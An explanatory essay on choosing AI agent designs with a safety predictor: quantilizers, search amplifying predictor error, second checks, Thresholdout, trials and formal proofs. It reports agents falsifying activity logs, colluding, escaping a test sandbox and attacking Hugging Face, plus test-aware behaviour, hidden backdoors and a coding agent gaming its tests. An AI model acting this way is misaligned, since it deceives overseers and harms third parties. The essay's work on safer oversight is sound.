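A quantilizer limits the risk from each choice, but the total risk grows with the number of choices. If 50 projects each independently use a quantilizer with a 1 per cent chance of choosing a dangerous design, the chance that at least one does so is 39 per cent.

The increase is steeper when the harm comes from a combination of components. If developers pick the training data at random from the top tenth of options and then pick the safeguards the same way, a particular pairing of the two can be up to 100 times as likely as in a random design. Drawing a whole design from the top tenth would limit the increase to 10 times. With ten components chosen separately, the limit is 10 billion times. Each component is fairly ordinary, but the assembled agent may be unlike anything the base distribution would normally produce. MIRI lists repeated games among the situations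 that ordinary quantilizers handle badly, along with those in which ordinary actions tend to turn out extremely well or extremely badly.

Few people have tried to turn the idea into a working system. *Quantilization*, an encyclopedia entry on the forum LessWrong, calls it more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In 2019, Carey thought it was still unknown whether any important task met the conditions, and that experiments would be needed to find out.

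### What counts as one search

Developers who limit best-of-N to 100 designs need to know when they have reached 100, and that is harder than it sounds.

Discarded drafts make it hard to count how many designs a team has searched. A designer who has used the predictor for a year knows which kinds of design it scores poorly, and might reject nine ideas before submitting a tenth. The team's log lists only the tenth, although the predictor's earlier scores helped eliminate the other nine. Ideas rejected for reasons unrelated to the predictor's errors don't count as part of the search, but even the designer may be unable to tell which ones those were.

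The problem is worse when a design is revised repeatedly. In the earlier case of 20 modifications in each of 50 rounds, the log contains 1,000 scored designs. But keeping the best of 20 can make a particular modification up to 20 times as likely as choosing at random would, so a particular sequence of 50 modifications can become up to 20^50 (about 10^65) times as likely.

A team can also search over predictors. If it trains five versions and relies on the one that gives its favourite design a passing score, it has selected for error in that design's favour, even though it scored only one design.

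A limit on each team's search also does not limit the total across teams. If 20 rival companies use the same predictor and each builds the best of 100 designs, they score 2,000 designs in total. In the example with rare dangerous designs, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least one company builds a dangerous agent, although each company's own risk is 1 per cent. Whoever runs the predictor could keep a common log of queries, which would include all the rivals' queries but miss the drafts.

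A quantilizer avoids the need to count N, but developers must have the discipline to keep the scores from influencing the base distribution and to accept a single draw. If revisions after poor scores made dangerous designs 20 times as common among the candidates, the chance of choosing one at q = 1 per cent would rise from 1 to 20 per cent. Accepting a single draw would be hard because the design drawn will usually score lower than others on the same list. A team that draws three times and keeps the best triples the upper limit on its risk, and a team that keeps drawing until it gets the top design is using best-of-N again.

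### Sampling in proportion to a score

Developers could replace the cutoff with a random choice that favors better-scoring designs without ruling out the rest. In the 2025 Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues plan a similar method for proposing scientific experiments. The more an experiment is expected to teach, the more likely a generator would be to propose it. They would train the generator as a GFlowNet, a kind of network that learns to produce objects with probability proportional to a given weight.

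Any such rule has a limit like the quantilizer's. If developers multiply each design's base probability by a weight, no design becomes more likely by a factor of more than

highest weight / average weight

For a quantilizer, the weights are 1 in the top fraction q and 0 elsewhere, so the factor is 1/q. If the weight is the predicted probability that a design is safe, the factor in the main example is only about 1.2, because most designs have fairly high predictions. Sampling this way is about as safe as a random draw and hardly more useful.

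Weights that grow exponentially favour high scores much more strongly. A common choice is e^(score/T), where lowering the temperature, T, strengthens this effect. At T = 2, the chance of choosing a dangerous design is about 1 per cent, the same as for the quantilizer, but ordinary choices have an average true safety of only 0.5, compared with the quantilizer's 1.89. At T = 1, their average true safety rises to 1.0, but the chance of a dangerous design rises to 45 per cent. Lowering the temperature until ordinary choices are as safe on average as the quantilizer's makes a dangerous choice almost certain. The choice is still random, but that gives little protection when one design's weight can be enormous. Bengio and colleagues note that changing the temperature can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimizer.

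Bayes' rule shows how sampling high-probability plans could mimic reward maximization, as the 2025 paper warns. Say developers ask for a design of the kind people might write, on the assumption that the resulting agent runs for ten years without causing harm. The predictor then samples from

P(design | success) = P(design) × P(success | design) / P(success)

Since P(success | design) cannot exceed 1, no design becomes more than 1/P(success) times as likely as before. If the predictor puts P(success) at 1 in 100, the selection is no stronger than a quantilizer's with q at 1 per cent. If developers demand an outcome to which the predictor assigns a one-in-a-billion chance, a design that it wrongly predicts will succeed can become a billion times as likely. Such a request has nearly the same effect as an instruction to maximize, although it doesn't contain one.

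As a safeguard, Bengio and colleagues suggest in the 2025 paper rejecting questions whose premise has a very small probability, mainly because the answers may be numerically unstable or exploit loopholes in the safety rules. Such a cutoff also limits selection, because with a minimum of 1 per cent, no single question could make any design more than 100 times as likely as it was before. Developers could still get round the cutoff by imposing ten conditions in turn, each with a 10 per cent chance given the ones before, so it would have to apply to the combined probability of the whole series.

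### The case against scoring plans at all

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner objects to having one part of a system propose plans and another part grade them. If the proposer's only aim is a high grade, a plan that misleads the grader can achieve it. For example, if the grader predicts how many diamonds a plan will produce, such a proposer aims for a high prediction, whether or not the plan would produce any diamonds.

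Turner compares two children. One wants to do whatever their mother would judge to be hard work, and the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first. As they get cleverer, the first child discovers what sways the mother's judgement, but knowing this wouldn't help the second child work hard.

Turner doubts that making the grader smarter along with the proposer is enough. Judging a plan may not be easier than writing one when the plan is written to exploit the judge. Turner put the chance that nobody will train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent proposer at about 95 per cent, and at about 90 per cent if the grader is somewhat more intelligent. Turner also doubts that quantilizers solve the problem, since someone still has to find a base distribution and a cutoff that leave mostly good plans. Turner instead favours training agents to care about the outcome itself.

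Critics replied that this moves the problem elsewhere, because training an agent to value diamonds also requires information about what is good, and that information can be wrong. If the trainers mistakenly reward pictures of diamonds, they may get an agent that ingeniously pursues pictures. Turner answered that an agent's values can be somewhat wrong without ruining the result, whereas one badly overrated plan among an astronomical number can ruin a search. The critics did not accept that errors in an agent's values do so little harm. They added that a grader only has to be good enough that this particular proposer can't exploit its errors.

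Another reply was that the argument works against simple, fixed graders facing an enormous range of plans, but not against every grader. Turner then clarified that comparing five plans and choosing the most appealing is fine, and so is using a grader during training. The objection applies when the grade is the main thing the system pursues.

With that clarification, the argument has limited force against a team of people comparing a few designs. They want a safe agent and would drop a design if they noticed that its score came from a quirk of the predictor. The argument is much stronger against a program that revises designs automatically, because all the program does is raise the score. It also applies to an agent that uses the predictor's probabilities to choose its own actions. The critics are right, though, that developers who give up scores still need evidence. If they train an agent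 to have good values, they still have to find out whether they succeeded.

### Asking for mechanisms instead of scores

Developers could ask the predictor how things work instead of which design is best. They might ask why a certain kind of training makes agents resist being switched off, or which experiment would distinguish between two explanations. The developers would then use the answers to write a design themselves.

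The Scientist AI proposal suits this use. Bengio and colleagues expect its theories to be short causal explanations in mathematics or ordinary language, and they want users to be able to question any step in more detail. In their research cycle, the system proposes competing theories, people run experiments to tell them apart, and the results go back into the data. People can test an explanation on small, harmless systems before relying on it for a dangerous one, and they can use it to inform many designs.

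This also removes much of the selection. If developers write 30 questions about mechanisms before seeing any answers, and use all 30 answers, some answers will be wrong, but the developers won't have selected for overly optimistic ones.

The explanations also have limits. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor's most accurate answers will often come from fast approximations that nobody can fully interpret, just as a physicist can predict how water will flow without explaining each step. They also propose training the system to look for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in its predictions. This is also a search, and it may find false explanations, since they can reduce uncertainty as effectively as true ones.

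The larger difficulty is that a designer who has written an agent from the 30 answers will naturally ask the predictor what is wrong with it, fix the weakness it identifies, and ask again. After 40 rounds, the designer has searched for a design in which the predictor finds no weakness. Explanations may even make this search faster than scores would, because they identify the part to change, whereas a score shows only that the design did badly.

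Human judgement filters out some errors. No competent engineer would accept reordered modules and renamed settings as safety improvements, although an automatic search would. But the engineer would accept every rule added to the heavily patched design described earlier, because each rule made sense and the engineer had the same blind spots as the predictor.

People are searching again if the predictor's verdict on a design decides whether they keep revising it. A team could prevent this by finishing its questions about mechanisms before it writes the design, and by submitting the finished design only once. If the design failed, the team would have to accept the failure or start again from new evidence, such as an experiment, instead of editing the design until it passed. That would be slow, and a company would find it hard to follow this rule when its design was nearly acceptable and a competitor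 was close behind.

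## Can a second check or a proof rescue the chosen design?

Developers who have picked the design with the highest score can have a different evaluator score it before they build anything. They learn less from the second score if the two evaluators make the same mistakes.

Let ρ be the correlation between the evaluators' errors, and suppose that both sets of errors are normal, have the same spread and are independent of true safety. If the first evaluator's error on a design is e, the second's error on it averages ρ × e. Developers chose the winner by its first score alone, so their choice affects the second error only through this link:

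winner's expected error under the second evaluator = ρ × winner's expected error under the first

The design chosen from 1,000 has an average true safety of 2.29, and its safety estimate has an average error of 2.29. The table shows how a second evaluator would assess it. In the last column, developers build the design only if its second score implies at most a 0.2 per cent chance of serious harm, which requires a score of about 4.0.

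| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Winner's average error under the second evaluator | Winner's average second score | Chance that the winner passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.29 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 3.44 | 28% |
| 1 | 2.29 | 4.58 | 90% |

Only about 1 per cent of winners are really that safe. Even the independent evaluator passes too many, because it can overrate a winner too. But it stops most of the winners that developers should not build, whereas an evaluator with ρ = 1 only repeats the first score.

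If the same predictor scores a design twice, the errors in the two scores are strongly correlated (ρ is close to 1), because most of the error comes from the predictor's data, prior and network weights, which stay the same between queries. Rewording the question changes only the part of the error that depends on wording. If that part is a tenth of the error variance, ρ is 0.9 and the winner's second score still averages 4.35. Another predictor trained on the same records might be a better check, but Eisenstein and colleagues found that even separately pretrained reward models shared some errors.

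A low correlation can also be misleading if the errors are not normally distributed. In the earlier example, one design in 10,000 has a true safety of −10 and a score of 10. If two evaluators both overrate these designs by 20 and otherwise make independent errors, the correlation between their errors is only about 0.04. Yet the second evaluator would also give every dangerous winner a score of 10. Developers need to know how often the second evaluator is wrong when the first is badly wrong, but an ordinary sample of designs will contain almost no such cases.

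Engineers face the same problem with backup parts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual rule that if two components fail independently, each at most once in n times, they fail together at most once in n² times. By that rule, two independent checks that each miss one dangerous design in 100 would both miss only one in 10,000. But if half of each check's misses come from a shared blind spot, both miss about one in 200.

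### When the check becomes part of the search

An independent check gives an unbiased estimate only if its results aren't used to choose the design. If the chosen design fails the check and developers revise it until it passes, they are selecting for the check's errors as well as the predictor's.

Developers could instead have both evaluators score all 1,000 designs and build the one with the highest average. If the errors are independent, the chosen design's true safety rises from 2.29 to 2.65. But its second score, which would be unbiased if it weren't used to choose the design, now overstates its safety by 1.32 on average. Developers therefore can't use the same second scores both to improve the choice and to get an unbiased estimate of the chosen design's safety.

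Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) with a holdout set, data that analysts set aside to test a finished model. They simulated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 measurements and a yes-or-no label assigned at random, and set half of the records aside. Their simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It appeared to be over 63 per cent accurate on the holdout set, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50 per cent.

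Each of those measurements matched the holdout labels better than chance by only about 0.015 standard deviations. Over 500 measurements, this adds up to about 7.6, while the total has a standard deviation of about 22, which is enough to get 63 per cent of the labels right. Tiny errors accumulated in the same way in the design with 1,000 irrelevant details.

Dwork and colleagues' remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls access to the holdout set. When an analyst asks for a classifier's accuracy, the program calculates it on both the training data and the holdout set. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies randomly, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns only that they roughly agree. Otherwise it returns the holdout figure with some noise added. After doing this a set number of times, it stops returning figures. In the simulation,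 this prevented the false result, and the reported accuracy was off by no more than about 4 percentage points.

This works because the analyst learns so little about the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues also analyse a simpler version that returns only pass or fail. Twenty verdicts can come in about a million different sequences, and each sequence could lead developers to a different design. If a design fixed in advance has a chance β of passing by luck, the final design's chance could be up to about a million times β. If the check shuts down after two failures, only 211 sequences are possible, so the limit is 211 times β.

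The number of questions that Thresholdout can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, n, but only while fewer than roughly n² of them reveal overfitting. The limit is stricter when a method must answer every question accurately, including those that reveal overfitting. Under cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can do this for more than about n² questions if an adversary who knows the true distribution chooses each one in light of earlier answers. Developers may never face such an adversary, but an automatic search could ask a great many questions.

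The formula in the proof also requires about 17 million holdout records to guarantee answers to 1,000 questions to within 10 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence and a budget of ten failures. About 530 records would be enough if developers fixed all the questions in advance. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the proof's settings for direct use, and looser ones worked in their simulation with 10,000 records.

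For agent designs, the holdout set might be a private collection of test situations. Thresholdout could then stop developers from tailoring a design to those situations, but developers who revise the design after every failure would soon use up the budget. Thresholdout also wouldn't help if the agent later faced different kinds of situations, because its guarantee assumes that the holdout set is a random sample of what the agent will encounter.

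### Building the design on a small scale

Developers could build a limited version of the chosen design and run it in a contained setting. This trial would measure what the agent does, so errors in the trial should be mostly unrelated to the predictor's errors.

Testing can reveal common failures fairly quickly, but rare ones take much longer. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. A car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete the trial safely 37 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident, developers could claim only that the car fails less than three times per million miles. Even that claim assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

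In the search through 10,000 designs, a dangerous design wins 63 per cent of the time. If a trial exposes nine in ten dangerous designs and clears all the ordinary ones, a winner that passes has a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the trial exposes only one in ten, because the danger usually appears only after it ends, the chance is still 61 per cent.

An agent might behave well in a trial because it recognises that it is being tested. *AI Safety* describes OpenAI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, in which agents developed a way to make their activity records show one command when they had run another. About 7 per cent of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. *AI Safety* suggests silent monitoring through a one-way channel that the agent cannot access. The monitoring would be harder to detect, but the agent could still infer from the task that it was in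 a test.

Some failures occur only when there are many agents. In the same incident, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A trial of one isolated agent could not have revealed this failure. The attack also happened during testing, so a trial can cause the harm it is meant to prevent.

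A short trial cannot show how an agent will behave after a year of changing its surroundings, or once it has access to money and servers it lacked in the trial. An untrusted AI system that supplied the design could also have hidden a back door in it. Dalrymple and colleagues cite research showing that a back door can be cryptographically hard to detect for anyone who doesn't know what triggers it.

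### Proving that the design is safe

A proof can cover situations that no trial has included. Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Bengio, propose a scheme called guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the agent's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the agent meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it does not.

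For a self-driving car, the world model would describe the roads, the sensors and the other drivers, and the specification might forbid collisions. The verifier would try to prove that the car's controller avoids collisions in every situation the model allows.

Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof, so people don't have to understand the agent or even the proof. A sound checker never accepts a false proof, no matter how many an untrusted program submits. A larger search therefore doesn't increase the chance of accepting a false proof, and developers don't need to correct for the size of the search as they do with simultaneous bounds.

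Only actual proofs and sound bounds have this advantage. The definition of guaranteed safe AI also allows risk estimates that become accurate only with unlimited computing power, and a search can exploit the errors they make with limited computing power. Proof checkers can have faults too. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions that Lean, a widely used language for computer-checked proofs, has had a bug that affected its soundness. Developers could guard against such bugs by running each proof through a second, independently written checker.

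### Errors in the world model

A safety proof applies to the real world only as far as the world model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. They also give a bound that allows for errors in the model. If the model has at most a chance ε of being wrong at each of n steps, an agent proven safe in the model will be safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error chance of one in 10,000 and 10,000 steps, that lower bound is about 37 per cent.

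The calculation requires ε to hold for the agent that developers actually choose, not just for typical agents. Suppose one design in 1,000 has a proof and is truly safe, while one in 10,000 is dangerous but has a proof because of a gap in the model. Developers who build the first design they find with a proof will get a dangerous one 9 per cent of the time. Suppose they instead examine 10,000 designs and build the most capable one with a proof. The dangerous designs may be the most capable, because the gap lets them do things that the specification should have ruled out. In that case, the developers will build a dangerous one 63 per cent of the time.

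The world model could come from the predictor itself. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss learning a distribution over theories, as Bengio proposes. A proof based on those theories would remove errors in the reasoning from theory to safety score. But if every theory omitted the same hazard, the proof would omit it too, so the proof would not be an independent check on the predictor's theories.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue in response to such worries that a world model can be built to include its own uncertainty and overestimate what might go wrong. For example, the model could cover a wide range of ways people might respond to the agent, and the verifier would have to prove safety for all of them. A wider range makes the proof more trustworthy, but fewer designs can pass.

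Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. That is a good reason to think such models can exist, but the agent's model may be inside a network that nobody can interpret, and developers need one they can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict, especially in models of people.

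### Specifications under optimization

The specification can fail even if the world model is perfect. Suppose the specification requires that the agent never delete a backup file. A search could find a design that overwrites the file with zeros, along with a valid proof that the design never deletes anything. *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a coding agent made a database six times faster by dropping the requirement to store data and still passed every test.

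Bengio and colleagues think that a definition of harm able to withstand optimization pressure would arguably solve alignment. They add that their own definition need not be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. That defence is weaker when developers search for designs that provably avoid harm under the definition, because the search checks every candidate against it, and some that pass may cause harm the definition omits. *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) argues that a complete specification of harm is impossible.

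A specification has an advantage over a score if an agent can satisfy it completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues require, because there is then nothing to gain by optimizing further. This helps if safe designs are common enough for developers to find one early. If almost no designs can satisfy the specification, the search will still be long, and loopholes may be easier to find than safe designs.

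Formal statements are easy to get wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and setting a, b and c to zero solves aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. The mistake does little damage, because nobody can prove the false statement. A safety specification that is too strict fails in the same harmless way, but one that is too weak admits dangerous designs, and a search favours those whenever they are easier to find or score higher.

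In mathematics, a successful proof can be evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that an AI system proved the theorem, since a mistake would probably have made the statement false. The same reasoning is much weaker for a design search, because the specification stays fixed while the designs change, and the search may eventually find a design that satisfies even a faulty specification.

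### What proofs covered by late 2026

Proofs about ordinary software have become much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, describe AI agents that wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to individual machine instructions.

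Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, write that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. Even in pure mathematics, people have to check what a proof covers. According to Xena, OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its theorems in October 2026, but in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

Results about learned agents are much narrower. Engineers can prove that some controllers for robots and drones will keep the machines within a safe region. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that measure how far a learned world model departs from the environment, and others that guarantee an update will not make an agent's policy worse. It treats general, verifiable world models as a goal for future research. *The Singapore Consensus on Global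 AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority, and says some kinds are still hard to build. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Yu (2026), says accurate prediction is not enough, because errors elsewhere in the system can still lead to unsafe decisions.

None of these results comes close to a proof that a general-purpose agent will avoid serious harm in the open world. Funding has also moved towards more tractable problems. ARIA (2025), the British research agency where Dalrymple worked, said it had dropped the machine-learning part of its programme on guaranteed safety and broadened its work on proof tools. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has focused on those tools and on cybersecurity since May 2026.

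Machine-checked proofs work best for properties that people can state exactly. A neural network is a computer program, so people can prove facts about its calculations. But a proof that an agent is harmless needs a model of everyone and everything the agent might affect, rather than just the processor and attacker needed for a proof about Signal's code.

The proof tools may therefore be more useful for the systems around the agent. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that provably refuse logins without the right credentials, and DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. In the OpenAI incident, agents reached the internet through a flaw in the service that installed software for their supposedly isolated test environment. A service proven unable to send requests anywhere else would have blocked that route, if the proof's assumptions about the software and hardware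 were true. This safeguard would have worked even if a predictor had badly overrated the agents' safety, but it would not have made the agents safer outside the test.
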